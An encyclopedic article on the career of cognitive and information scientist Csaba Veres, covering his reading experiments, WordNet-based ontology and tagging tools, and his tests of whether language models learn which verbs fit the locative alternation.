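# Csaba Veres: Career and Research on Word Meaning, Ontologies and Language Models

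## What was Csaba Veres trained in, and where has he worked?

Csaba Veres is a cognitive scientist who became an information scientist. He is an emeritus member of the Department of Information Science and Media Studies at the University of Bergen in Norway. He began with experiments on how people recognise words and read sentences. From 2002 he published on information systems, largely on how to give computers usable descriptions of what words and data mean. In 2019 he began to test what neural language models can learn from text, and in 2021 and 2022 he argued that large language models should be called corpus models because they model the texts they were trained on.

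His work on language models drew on both fields. Linguists and psychologists had long asked whether anyone could learn a language from examples alone, and he asked the same question about machines. In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) also drew on computing by comparing human languages with programming languages, whose designers write the grammar down in advance.

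### Five ideas from linguistics and computing

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people understand, produce and learn language, and much of it concerns the limits on their ability to do so. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Miller and Chomsky proposed an early model in 1963 of how someone with a finite memory could analyse a sentence as it unfolds. They used it to predict that people would have trouble with clauses nested inside clauses. People do struggle with "the article that the professor that everyone loves had assigned", although it is grammatical.

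Lexical semantics is the study of what words mean and how their meanings affect the sentences they can appear in. *Give* and *donate* describe much the same act, but English speakers accept "I gave Roy a book" and reject "I donated Roy a book". Someone who knows the verb *donate* therefore knows which sentences it can appear in, as well as what donating is. *Self supervised learning and the poverty of the stimulus* (Veres and Sampson, 2023) includes this contrast among its examples.

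A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that produces all and only the well-formed sentences of a language. Veres reproduces a small example that the linguist Noam Chomsky published in 1957, in which NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, T for the article and N for noun:

- Sentence → NP + VP
- NP → T + N
- VP → Verb + NP
- T → the
- N → man, ball, etc.
- Verb → hit, took, etc.

To derive a sentence, one starts with the symbol *Sentence* and repeatedly replaces the symbol on the left of an arrow with what is on its right. *Sentence* becomes NP + VP, the VP becomes Verb + NP, each NP becomes T + N, and the last three rules supply the words to give *the man hit the ball*. The same rules also produce *the ball took the man*, which is grammatical but odd in meaning. They never produce *man the hit ball the*. Chomsky meant such a grammar to describe competence, the knowledge a speaker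 has. Psycholinguists can time performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion and also depends on attention and memory.

In information science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A hospital ontology might specify that a nurse is a kind of employee and that every ward belongs to a department. A program can then use it to work out that a search for employees should also return nurses.

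A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to strings of words. For three words, it can calculate P(w1, w2, w3) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2), where each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. The formula has no terms for noun phrases or verbs. Engineers usually train such a model to predict missing or next words in a large body of text. After *the man hit the*, a good model gives *ball* a much higher probability than *took*.

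### Degrees and thesis

Veres studied in Melbourne before he went to the United States. In *The Pros and Cons of Masked Priming*, the psycholinguist Kenneth Forster cites Veres's 1986 honours thesis at Monash University, "Factors affecting word selection in a masked prime paradigm". In Australia an honours thesis is part of a first degree, so Veres very probably took his at Monash, though the citation does not give the degree's subject.

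He then took a PhD in cognitive science at the University of Arizona in Tucson. In the author biography at the end of his 2022 paper, Veres writes that his thesis was in psycholinguistics, on the role of meaning in sentence representation and parsing, which is working out a sentence's grammatical structure while hearing or reading it. He doesn't give the thesis's title, year or adviser. The best evidence of when he was at Arizona is a funding note in a 1997 paper on sentence reading. The university's Cognitive Science Program supported him during the research, and the first experiment was ready for a conference in March 1994.

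The topic was contested. OECS traces the dispute to models by Kimball, Fodor and Frazier, who held that people analyse the grammar of a sentence in relative isolation from everything else they know. For example, evidence cannot examine anything, so in a sentence that begins *the evidence examined*, *examined* is unlikely to be the main verb. A reader who used that knowledge at once would expect a continuation such as *by the lawyer*, but in these models readers form their first analysis without it. Psycholinguists spent much of the 1980s testing whether plausibility, word frequency or the animacy of a noun could influence the first analysis, and by 1994 a rival account had emerged in which all these sources of information compete from the start.

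Forster, who published two papers with Veres in these years, worked on the same issue. On the University of Arizona's *Kenneth Forster* page, he says his central question is whether the language processor divides into separate levels for words, syntax and meaning, and he lists the effect of plausibility on sentence processing among his topics. He therefore probably influenced the thesis, but this doesn't show that he supervised it.

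### Experiments on reading and perception, 1997 to 1999

English verbs agree with the head noun of their subject, but speakers sometimes make the verb agree with another noun instead, as in *the producer of the adventure movies have arrived*. These errors are more likely when a plural noun follows a singular head than when a singular noun follows a plural head. In *Subject-verb agreement processes in comprehension*, Nicol, Forster and Veres (1997) asked whether the second noun also interferes when people read.

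They ran five reading experiments, and the reading times showed the same lopsided pattern as the speakers' errors. They also tested phrases such as *the label on the bottles*, which is grammatically singular but suggests many labels, one for each bottle. These phrases should be harder to read if readers track how many things a phrase refers to, but they caused no more difficulty than phrases that were singular in both grammar and meaning. A plural interfered only to the extent that it had a close syntactic link to the head noun phrase. In *the owner of the house who charmed the realtors*, for instance, the plural *realtors* is inside a relative clause, so its link to *owner* is more distant.

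In agreement, then, form disturbed readers but meaning apparently did not, which fits the view of parsing as a fairly isolated process. The experiment could have missed a small effect of meaning, but Bock and Miller's 1991 study of speech supports the result, having found the same thing. Nicol and colleagues concluded that speakers and readers may compute agreement in different ways, but that interference may arise in either case whenever they build a structure with a singular head and a plural after it.

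The citation database Scopus lists 152 citations of the paper by Nicol and colleagues, and later researchers have argued mainly about the cause of the effect. In *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009) propose that the reader searches memory for a noun with suitable features and sometimes retrieves the wrong one. They reject the idea that a reader's record of the subject's number is inherently prone to error. Nicol returned to the problem in *The time-course of feature interference in agreement comprehension*, where Tanner, Nicol and Brehm (2014) measured brain potentials and the time people took to judge sentences to find out when the interference begins.

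Veres's 1998 paper with Forster alone grew out of the honours thesis. It used masked priming in a lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. Priming occurs when another string, the prime, shown shortly beforehand, affects that decision. In the masked version that Forster describes, a row of eight hash marks appears for 500 milliseconds, then the prime in lower case for 60 milliseconds, then the target, the string to be judged, in capitals for 500 milliseconds. The hash marks and the target mask the prime, so people can usually tell that something was there but not what it was.

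Researchers hide the prime so that people can't use it to guess the target. Forster demonstrates this with six highly practised participants. When they could see the fragment *colos* before COLOSSAL, they answered 127 milliseconds faster than after an unrelated fragment, while the complete word *colossal* saved them only 89. The fragment helped more because visible fragments set up an expectation, and people did worse when the target didn't match it, making errors on 34.9 per cent of the words after unrelated fragments. With masked primes, the whole word helped more, saving 84 milliseconds compared with 41 for the fragment.

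Forster and Veres asked whether a prime's effect depends on whether it is itself a word. Both *junction* and *bunction* differ from FUNCTION by one letter, but only *junction* has an entry in the reader's mental dictionary. If words compete for recognition, *junction* should interfere with recognizing FUNCTION, and *bunction* should be the better prime. The size of that advantage depends on how strongly words compete. In one well-known computer model, nonword primes have the advantage when the inhibition between words is set to 0.25, but not when it is set to 0.05.

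In 1986 Veres found that nonword primes helped whether or not people could see them. Word primes helped at an interval of 50 milliseconds, with masking, but not at 500. The 1998 experiments confirmed the result for visible primes. For masked primes, the outcome depended on the nonwords that participants had to reject in the rest of the task. When these were very close to a real word, like UMBROLLA, the nonword prime *bunction* helped but the word prime *junction* did not. When they were slightly less close, like AMBROLLA, both kinds of prime helped equally. The closer nonwords also slowed decisions by about 50 milliseconds.

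Forster favours an explanation based on his own model of word recognition. A fast, rough search opens every dictionary entry that resembles the print, and a slower check then closes the wrong ones. A masked prime opens the target's entry early, and the mask prevents the check from closing it again, so the target has a head start. When *junction* precedes FUNCTION, however, two entries perfectly match what seems to be a single stimulus, and the system registers an error. Readers who must tell UMBROLLA from *umbrella* must avoid errors, so they analyse the target again from scratch and the head start is lost. When the prime is *bunction*, only one entry matches perfectly, so the system registers no error. An alternative explanation is that cautious readers require a closer match before they open any entry. Forster objects that this would have abolished priming from nonwords too.

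This explanation is ingenious, but Forster and Veres proposed it after seeing the result, and only as one of several possibilities. The finding was also awkward for masked priming, which appealed to researchers because they hoped it was free of strategy. Here the participants' strategy determined whether an effect appeared. Forster replies that the prime opens the entry every time and that strategy affects only whether the decision benefits. Lexical decision alone cannot easily separate the two, and he calls for evidence from a combination of tasks.

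Veres then moved from reading to perception, working with the psychologist Paul Bloom. Their short 1999 article in *Cognition*, "The perceived intentionality of groups", is about whether people see intentions in a group as they do in an individual. Chaminade, Kawato and Frith later studied the question with brain imaging in *Individuals’ and groups’ intentions in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2011). They showed participants moving dots that marked either the joints of one person performing an action or several agents responding to one another. Both displays activated an area towards the back of the medial frontal cortex, and only the group display activated another area further forward. The researchers took the overlap as support for the idea that people represent individuals’ and groups’ intentions similarly. This evidence is indirect, since one brain area can have more than one function.

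### Melbourne, the defence laboratory and Bergen

The publication list on the University of Bergen's *Csaba Veres* page, which runs to 2011, shows the change of field. Of its seven journal articles, the four from 1997 to 2001 are in journals of psychology and cognitive science, and the three from 2005 onwards are about information systems. He kept some interest in his earlier field. In 2010 he and A. Lehrer presented two experiments on how people process lexical blends, such as *brunch*, at a conference in Lyon.

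The jobs behind this change are harder to date, because Veres gives no years for them in his biography. He writes that after the doctorate he began work as a computer and information scientist at Melbourne University, where he was a senior lecturer in the Department of Information Systems. He was also a research scientist at the Australian Defence Science and Technology Organisation. His earliest paper in the *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, is "Using Psychology To Understand Conceptual Modelling", which he and Steve Hitchman presented in Gdansk in June 2002. Conceptual modelling is the work of setting out what a database or program has to represent before it is built, and the title suggests that he entered the field by applying psychology to it. The paper shows that he was working in the new field by 2002, but the bibliography does not list employers. The only dated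 evidence of the defence post is a 2009 technical report for the organisation, written with S. Ng, on using metadata and ontologies to manage information for a project called AIR7000.

It is also unclear exactly when he arrived in Bergen. He presented a paper with Andreas L. Opdahl in February 2010 and wrote with him again in 2020 and 2023, so his connection to Bergen may go back to 2010, though co-authors need not share an employer. The 2022 biography lists him as a full professor, and that year the Norwegian Research Council funded his work through a project called News Angler. Veres and Sampson still gave Bergen as his affiliation in August 2023. By June 2026 the University of Bergen directory listed him as emeritus, without giving his retirement year.

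He also worked outside universities, though he does not give dates for this work either. He consulted as head of AI for Flooved, an educational technology startup in London, and had two apps, MapXplore and AutoMind, in Apple's store. He also founded a Norwegian company, LexiTags, which shares its name with the software he presented in 2011 for labelling web content by word meaning.

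## How did he use word meaning to build ontologies and web tools?

Conceptual modellers must decide what counts as a separate concept. The designer of a hospital system, for example, must choose whether a prescription is a thing with its own record or a link between a doctor, a patient and a drug, and whether a nurse is a kind of employee or a person who may or may not work there. Designers usually record these choices in a diagram, and two designers can draw the same hospital differently without breaking the notation's rules. From 2002, Veres looked for guidance in psychology and linguistics because he thought that people already sort the world into concepts and that their words show how.

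### Diagrams and the mind

In *Psychological Foundations for Concept Modeling* (2004), Veres and Mansson argued that mental concepts are a better foundation for data models than a philosophical account of what exists, because a diagram represents what its designer perceives. They were replying to Wand, Storey and Weber, who in 1999 had used such a philosophical account to analyse how diagrams should represent relationships. Veres and Mansson took their account of concepts from cognitive science, and they cited *Semantics and Cognition* by the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who treats things, places, paths and events as basic categories of thought.

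The two approaches make opposite predictions about ternary relations, which link three things. Suppose Dr Lee prescribes aspirin to Bob and ibuprofen to Ann, while Dr Patel prescribes aspirin to Ann. A designer who splits prescriptions into two-way links will record that Lee prescribes aspirin, that Lee treats Ann and that Ann takes aspirin. All three statements are true, but together they wrongly suggest that Lee prescribed Ann's aspirin. A single three-way link avoids this mistake. Veres and Mansson found support for the prediction that follows from their mental categories, but from this one prediction, in a three-page paper, they drew the broad conclusion that properties of the mind should guide how people draw diagrams.

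In *Cognition and Modeling*, Veres and Mansson (2005) argue that when a notation has no precise meaning, the resulting models are subjective and ambiguous, because perception varies in ways that designers often don't notice. This is a good argument about diagrams that people use to explain a domain to one another. But a database also has to keep Lee's prescriptions separate from Patel's, however anyone perceives them.

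### WordNet and the meanings of "is a"

In 2004 Veres turned from diagrams to words, using WordNet, a lexical database that had itself begun in psychology. George Miller, who had earlier modelled sentence analysis with Chomsky, led the team that started it at Princeton University in 1985. Some psychologists thought that people store general facts once, high in a hierarchy, so that "has feathers" is stored with *bird* rather than with each kind of bird. Miller's team asked whether most of a language's vocabulary would fit such a hierarchy.

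The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. *Couch* belongs to {sofa, couch, lounge} and, as a verb in "let me couch that statement", to {frame, redact, cast, put, couch}. Links join the synsets. A noun x is a hyponym of y, and y is a hypernym of x, if English speakers accept "an x is a kind of y". The noun x is a meronym of y if they accept "an x is a part of y". *LexiTags* (Veres, 2011) gives the size of the database as 206,941 word-sense pairs.

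The University of Bergen lists four papers by Veres from 2004 on uses of WordNet, including designing ontologies, exchanging data between systems and interpreting medical records. One title calls WordNet a tool for "refining our intuitions". In the hospital example, a designer could check their intuitions against WordNet. *Ward* has separate synsets for part of a hospital, a district of a town and a person in someone's custody, so the designer has to pick one. WordNet also places *nurse* under *health professional* and not under *employee*, which might prompt the designer to ask whether every nurse is an employee, since some are self-employed.

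The answer matters because a program will apply it without exception. The semantic web is the effort to publish web data with machine-readable descriptions of what it refers to. Its basic format, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), expresses facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Ann – works in – Ward 3*. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) has what DERI (2010), a research institute in Ireland, calls more advanced semantics, and developers typically use it to write ontologies. If an OWL ontology makes A a subclass of B, every A is a B:

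∀x (A(x) → B(x))

If A is a subclass of B and B is a subclass of C, every A is a C. The English phrase *is a* does not always follow this rule. Many people will agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. A program given the first two statements would infer that it is.

Veres and Jennifer Sampson addressed the problem in a 2005 conference paper, "Ontology and Taxonomy: Why 'is-a' still isn't just 'is-a'". Veres (2006) cited it in *The Language of Folksonomies*, alongside an article by the linguist Anna Wierzbicka on why apples are not a "kind of fruit". Wierzbicka holds that category words group things in different ways. *Bird* names a kind of creature, so every sparrow is a bird. *Toy* groups things by what people do with them, so not every ball is a toy. *Furniture* collects different things that people keep in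 a house.

Veres's alternative was aggregation, in which an ontology relates members to a collection, or parts to a whole, without making them subtypes of it. Chairs and tables would then belong to a collection called furniture, and a program could not infer that whatever is true of furniture is true of each chair. In 2005 he presented one paper on implementing aggregation in OWL and another on generating aggregations automatically from the structure of a database. Aggregation takes more work for the designer because OWL has built-in subclass reasoning but no built-in relation between part and whole.

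### What people's tags reveal

Meanwhile, web users were classifying things without ontologists. Delicious, a bookmarking site, and Flickr, a photo site, let people tag items with any words they liked. The classification that emerges from many people's tags is called a folksonomy. The writer Clay Shirky argued that hierarchical classification of web resources was bound to fail and that simple tags worked better.

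Veres treated the tags as evidence of how people classify. In *The Language of Folksonomies* he used their linguistic features to separate tags that name a category, as in a taxonomy, from tags that describe a property. His later software kept this distinction by building its hierarchy from nouns, and he suggested using adjectives such as *Hungarian* and *amusing* as properties.

Tags also had well-known faults. One Delicious user tagged pages *ANT* for Actor Network Theory, a school of sociology, while most others used the same letters for a programming tool. Users could also file pages on one subject under *mac*, *macintosh* or *apple*. In a survey that Veres cites, 40 per cent of Flickr tags and 28 per cent of Delicious tags were misspelt, run together or otherwise unrecognised by dictionary software. But another study found 82 per cent of the 100 most popular Delicious tags in WordNet,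 along with 79 per cent of the top 1,000 and 61 per cent of the top 10,000. Veres concluded that most tags are dictionary words or compounds of them. A tagging tool could therefore ask people which sense they meant.

### LexiTags, from a typed word to a stored meaning

He developed such a tool, a bookmarking service called LexiTags, through the company he set up with his Bergen colleague Andreas Opdahl. Innovation Norway, a state agency, gave it a seed grant. Veres described the service in 2011 and again in a 2013 paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Crowdsourcing the Semantic Web*, edited by Acosta, Aroyo and colleagues.

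Suppose a user saves a photograph of a cat and types the tags *cat* and *cute*, which both start out undefined. When the user taps *cat*, the software lists ten senses from WordNet, including the animal {cat, true cat}, a man {guy, cat, hombre, bozo}, a person who gossips {cat, gossip}, the plant khat and the whip {cat-o'-nine-tails, cat}. The iPhone version showed five senses at first, each with a few related words. A larger browser version showed the synset and a short definition, with "(to)" before verbs and "(is)" before adjectives. The user picks the animal, defines *cute* in the same way and submits the entry. The software then deletes any tags that are still undefined.

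Few people will scroll through ten senses, so LexiTags put the most frequent ones first. In the 2011 version, tags that the user had already defined also helped to rank the senses of the next one. By 2013, however, Veres described only the ordering by frequency as working and said he was investigating the use of context. In his experience, the intended sense was among the first two or three. He gave no figures for this, and in 2011 he wrote that conclusive claims about usability would need extensive experiments.

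The service then stores an RDF record of the page, the user, the date and the tag. It stores the tag's label (the string the user typed) separately from its meaning (a link to a synset). The tags *cat* and *cats* therefore have different labels but the same meaning, and a search for the animal can find both without returning pages about whips. Because each synset has its own web address, other sites can refer to the same one. Data published with web addresses for things and links between datasets is called linked data. DBpedia, which republishes facts from Wikipedia as linked data, supplied entries for many of the people, companies and new technologies that WordNet lacked.

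According to Veres's 2013 paper, the software turned to DBpedia when WordNet had no entry for a word. This rule didn't help when WordNet had the word but not the intended sense. For example, WordNet lists *apple* only as a fruit and a tree, so a user who typed it for a page about the computer company would not have found the right sense.

### Building an ontology from the tags

SynsetTagger, which Veres wrote about with Kristian Johansen and Opdahl, turns the stored senses into a small ontology by following hypernym links upwards from each tag. From *cat* it reaches *feline*, then *carnivore*, and eventually *entity*, the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy. If the user has also tagged pages with *dog* and *bear*, their chains join the one from *cat* at *carnivore*. If the user had chosen the sense of *cat* that means a whip, the chain would have led to *whip*, *instrument* and *artifact* instead.

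Most of the inferred nodes add little, so the software prunes them. It keeps one only if

number of children ≥ k and distance from *entity* ≥ d,

where the user sets k and d. With k = 2, *feline* goes because only *cat* is beneath it, while *carnivore* stays because it has three branches. With k = 4, *carnivore* would go too.

Veres tried this on one user's collection of about 100 bookmarks and 400 tags. With both settings at 2, every tag except *weather* fell under a more general term, but he doubted that such general terms would help anyone browse. Raising k to 5 removed *measure*, which covered only *fund* and *date*. It also replaced *group* with *organization*, since the collection contained only three kinds of group but many kinds of organization. Veres judged the new hierarchy much more useful. He did not test the method on a second user's collection, ask anyone to search with it,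 or compare it with an ordinary list of tags, so the trial shows only that the method runs and gives sensible groupings on one collection.

He also wanted to add other WordNet relations to the result. WordNet lists *quorum* as a part of *organization*, so he suggested that an application could respond to the tag *Apple Inc.* by filling in the company's board of directors. This is a stretch, because a quorum is the number of members a meeting needs, and an ontology in which organizations have quorums contains nothing about directors.

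Veres proposed WordNet as an interlingua, a common language into which designers could translate the terms of their own ontologies. Designers who need to assign blame could map a term to *slip* or *mistake*, and others could use *error*. He did not think WordNet was a universal ontology. Following the computational linguist Graeme Hirst, he pointed out that ontologies aim for classes that exclude one another, while the meanings of words overlap. For example, a *slip* is an inadvertent mistake and a *blunder* is an embarrassing one, so a single mistake can be both.

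It was less clear that ordinary users would choose definitions for their tags. They used about four tags a page, so each bookmark required about four dictionary choices. Zigtag, an earlier service, had let people define tags later, and a large proportion were never defined. LexiTags deleted undefined tags, which kept its data clean, but users lost words they had typed. Veres had set the principle that semantic tagging must be no harder than ordinary tagging. In 2013 he conceded that it took "a little more work" and that users would need something in return, such as recommendations or automatic sorting. The software for this was unfinished, and in October 2014 the project's blog, LexiTags (2014), still directed readers to a prototype.

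### Web pages, apps and news

MaDaME, short for Meta Data Made Easy, lets people who build websites choose word senses in the same way. They already had a reason to label their content, because pages marked up with the schema.org vocabulary could appear with more detail in search results. The user selects a word on a page and chooses its sense. The software then finds the nearest type in schema.org and in SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, and inserts both into the page's code.

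Veres ran it on the tags for the film site IMDb. It correctly matched *movies* to schema.org's type for films, but it labelled *trailers* only as "Intangible", although schema.org has a type for videos. Part of the problem was schema.org itself, which had few types, some of them odd. For example, its type for beaches allowed a fax number. In *Making Sense of schema.org with WordNet* (2019), Veres used a mapping between schema.org's types and WordNet's synsets to investigate such conceptual biases.

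The dblp bibliography also lists papers on his two apps. MapXplore (2012) drew on linked data, and AutoMind Creator (2016) used it to make mind maps, diagrams of ideas branching out from a topic.

"Strong Cognitive Symbiosis" (2017) is a general defence of software that relies on human judgement. Companies such as IBM were promoting "cognitive computing", but Veres used simple examples from language to argue that the old problems of artificial intelligence remained. He preferred computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider's idea that computers should work in partnership with people and improve their thinking. In Veres's strong version, person and machine depend on each other rather than merely cooperate. LexiTags fits this description because its hierarchy depends on the word senses a person chooses, and it arranges the person's bookmarks in a way that would be tedious to do by hand.

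Researchers on Bergen's News Angler project worked on a platform to help journalists find angles, or perspectives from which to report an event. They studied knowledge graphs, networks in which named relations connect people, places and events. News arrives too fast for anyone to label it word by word, so software has to build these graphs by finding the names in news reports and then working out how they are related. Veres co-wrote a 2020 survey of methods for finding names and gave a talk on extracting relations in 2021.

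He and five co-authors also wrote "Semantic Knowledge Graphs for the News", a 38-page review, published online in 2022, of the use of these graphs in producing, distributing and reading news. Opdahl is listed first and the others alphabetically, so Veres's place at the end doesn't show how much he contributed.

### Hand-built meanings and neural models

By the time of News Angler, neural networks could represent a word's meaning as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the words that occur around it in text. Ordinary embeddings give *cat* one list for all its senses, but the AutoExtend method uses WordNet to calculate a separate list for each sense. In *Visualising WordNet Embeddings* (2019), Veres compressed these lists to points on a flat plot and reported, as a preliminary result, that their positions showed interesting relations between senses.

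Later neural models removed much of the need for a tool like LexiTags, because they use the surrounding text to distinguish the animal from the whip, so nobody has to choose from a list. But work on wordnets continued. At the Global WordNet Conference in 2025, keynote speakers discussed the role of these databases in the era of large language models, and a panel considered wordnets for ancient languages, including Old English and Coptic. An Italian project was building them for Latin, Ancient Greek and Sanskrit. The surviving texts in such languages are limited, which makes scholars' judgements about meaning more valuable, and a wordnet lets other scholars inspect and correct them.

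## Can language models learn which verbs fit which sentences?

Starting in 2019, Veres studied whether neural models can learn from text how a verb's meaning limits the sentences it can appear in. He had studied a similar question in his doctoral thesis.

### Pour, fill and load

English speakers can load hay into a wagon or load the wagon with hay, a choice between two sentence patterns called the locative alternation. *Pour* and *fill* also describe moving something somewhere, but each allows only one pattern. People pour water into a glass but don't "pour the glass with water", and they fill a glass with water but don't "fill water into the glass".

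A child who has heard *load* and *spray* in both patterns might conclude that *pour* allows both too. Children do make such mistakes, and Veres and Sampson quote one who said "I'm gonna cover a screen over me". Children outgrow these mistakes, although adults rarely correct them and children tend to ignore the corrections they get. People use new verbs in patterns they have never heard them in, yet they learn to avoid the wrong uses with no obvious difference between the verbs to guide them. Linguists call this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who discussed it in 1979.

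The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1989 that "load hay into the wagon" and "load the wagon with hay" differ subtly in meaning. The first means making the hay move, and could describe a single shovelful. The second means changing the state of the wagon by moving hay into it, which is why it suggests a full wagon. A verb can therefore appear in both forms only if its meaning specifies both a kind of motion and an end state. *Smear* specifies both, but *pour* specifies only the motion and *fill* only the end state.

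This condition is not enough, because dripping water leaves a floor covered in drops, but people don't say "drip the floor with water". Pinker added narrower rules for small classes of verbs. Verbs that describe applying force to a substance, such as *spray*, *splash* and *squirt*, alternate, but verbs that describe letting gravity move it, such as *drip*, *dribble* and *pour*, do not. In his account, children have to learn exactly what each verb means, but the rules that link meaning to sentence structure are universal and unlearned.

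On the rival account, learners notice which sentences they never hear. A child hears "pour water into the glass" so often that the pattern becomes fixed, an effect called entrenchment. In pre-emption, the child hears this sentence when "pour the glass with water" would have served equally well, and infers that adults don't say the second one. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott showed in 2010 that a statistical model could learn in roughly this way. The model estimated how much verbs in general alternate between the two patterns and how much each verb does, and it treated departures from the expected frequencies as evidence.

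Veres and Sampson object that there are infinitely many sentences a learner never hears, so the learner must already know which absences matter. Perfors and colleagues had built that knowledge into their model. Veres and Sampson also borrow Pinker's objection about rare verbs, which is that "I ladled the floor with paint" sounds wrong even though hardly anyone has heard *ladle* often enough to notice that it never appears in that pattern. Both objections are weaker than they look. A learner who knows *load* and *spray* has a reason to notice when one particular pattern is missing, and could judge *ladle* by its resemblance to *pour*.

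### Why test this on a machine?

Baker's paradox is a case of the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that learners hear too little language to explain what adult speakers know. As Pearl lays out the argument in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, the data fit more than one hypothesis, but children still settle on the right one, so they must bring some knowledge or ability to the task. For example, "Pour water into the glass" fits both the hypothesis that *pour* allows only this pattern and the hypothesis that it allows a second one. Negative evidence, information that a particular sentence is not acceptable, would decide between them.

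Pearl stresses that the child need not bring innate knowledge of language to the task. The child could instead bring a general ability to favour the hypothesis that makes the data more likely. For example, if *pour* allowed both patterns equally, the chance that ten uses in a row would all have *into* would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, compared with 1 if it allowed only *into*.

Language models can be used to test the claim because nobody marks the bad sentences in the text they learn from. Veres and Sampson thought that the transformer, the network design behind these models, was unlikely to have biases specific to language, since it also works on proteins and computer code. The test is better at supporting the poverty of the stimulus than at refuting it. In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) estimate that the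 text used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, equals about 730 years of a child's experience. If a model failed with that much text, a child's few years of input would seem even less likely to be enough, but its success would not show that a child could learn from so much less.

### From 24 alternations to one

Models already did well on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers fine-tune a model by training it further on some of the labelled sentences, then test it on the rest. By 2019 a transformer called XLNet had scored higher than people. Veres and Bjørn Helge Sandblåst argued that CoLA mixes many kinds of error and that a model could learn to spot many of them from text. According to the abstract in News Angler's *Csaba Veres presents paper about learnability and verb semantics at AI 2019*, they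 wanted a test in which each mistake a model made would point to a particular gap in its knowledge of verb meaning.

Veres and Sandblåst fine-tuned XLNet on CoLA and tested it on 24 alternations from a catalogue by the linguist Beth Levin. Its scores ranged from perfect to chance or below. It correctly accepted "I admired him for his honesty" and rejected "I sensed him for his eagerness", but the locative alternation was among its worst results. They took the results as support for the poverty of the stimulus. But they had chosen all the alternations because they hypothesized that nobody could learn them from text alone, so the perfect scores need as much explanation as the failures.

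In *You Can't Learn What's Not There* (2021), Veres and Sampson focused on the locative. They tested two models and found "little evidence" that either could learn which verbs alternate. The models were probably BERT, released by Google in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more data, because both appear in the first experiment of their longer 2023 paper.

### The 2023 experiments

For the longer paper, they wrote 274 sentences. Half had alternating verbs like *load*, and all of these were acceptable. The other 137 had verbs like *pour* or *fill*, and about half of these sentences used the verb in the wrong pattern. One hundred people recruited online rated these 137 on a six-point scale. They did not rate the alternating sentences, because people in pilot studies had made almost no mistakes on them.

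Veres and Sampson scored the answers with the Matthews correlation. It is 1 when every answer is right, 0 when the answers are no better than chance and −1 when every answer is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of good sentences accepted and bad ones rejected. FP is the number of bad sentences accepted, and FN the number of good ones rejected. On verbs like *fill*, BERT accepted all the good sentences but rejected only 16 per cent of the bad ones. With 100 of each, TP = 100, FN = 0, TN = 16 and FP = 84, so

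MCC = (100 × 16 − 84 × 0) / √(184 × 100 × 100 × 16) ≈ 0.29.

The published figure is 0.27. Plain accuracy would be 58 per cent, which doesn't show that BERT answered yes to almost everything. The figures agree less well for RoBERTa on verbs like *pour*, where the published accuracies imply about 0.49 but the paper reports 0.40.

A second experiment compared five models that other people had already fine-tuned on CoLA. It added a third set of sentences about solids, with verbs such as *attach* and *glue*. English speakers can say "attach shelves to the wall" but not "attach the wall with shelves". Veres and Sampson then tested two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, without fine-tuning them on CoLA.

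| | Verbs like *pour* | Verbs like *fill* | Verbs for solids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-instruct-beta) | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

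ELECTRA-large scored higher than people on two of the three types. The human score of 1.00 on solids comes from a preliminary study with a few volunteers. Veres and Sampson concluded that there was some evidence that models could learn the pattern, but they attributed the success partly to fine-tuning. CoLA's labels provide negative evidence. For example, CoLA marks "Carla poured the pitcher with lemonade" as unacceptable, so a model fine-tuned on it gets help that children don't.

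They also suspected shortcut learning, in which a model solves a task by using a feature that is only correlated with the right answer. When they plotted BERT's embeddings of the verbs, *pour* and *dribble* lay close to *spray* and *sprinkle*. All four describe things people do with liquids, so BERT might extend the patterns of *spray* to *pour* without any grasp of force and gravity. If so, verbs for solids should be easier for the models. People did find them easier, but only one of the five models, ELECTRA-base, did better on them than on verbs like *pour*, so there is little direct evidence for this shortcut.

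### Was fine-tuning the reason?

All five models in the second experiment were fine-tuned on CoLA, but only ELECTRA-large did well, so CoLA's labels cannot fully explain its success. ELECTRA's original training may matter more. During that training, a small network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to detect the replacements. This gives it a kind of automatic negative evidence before fine-tuning.

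The pair of sentences about Carla and her lemonade in Veres and Sampson's test also appears in CoLA, so a model could have memorised at least one answer. BERT apparently hadn't, because they cite the bad sentence as one it wrongly accepted. A better experiment would remove every locative sentence from CoLA, fine-tune the same model on what remained and see whether its score fell.

Veres and Sampson relied instead on GPT-3, which they said had received no labelled data. They asked it whether each sentence was grammatical, yes or no. On 32 sentences from CoLA, the same prompt gave correlations of 0.70 and 0.88 for the two versions of GPT-3, so both could do the task in general. But both versions accepted nearly all the locative sentences. Veres and Sampson called this "ungrammaticality blindness" and concluded that GPT-3 had not learned the restriction from text alone.

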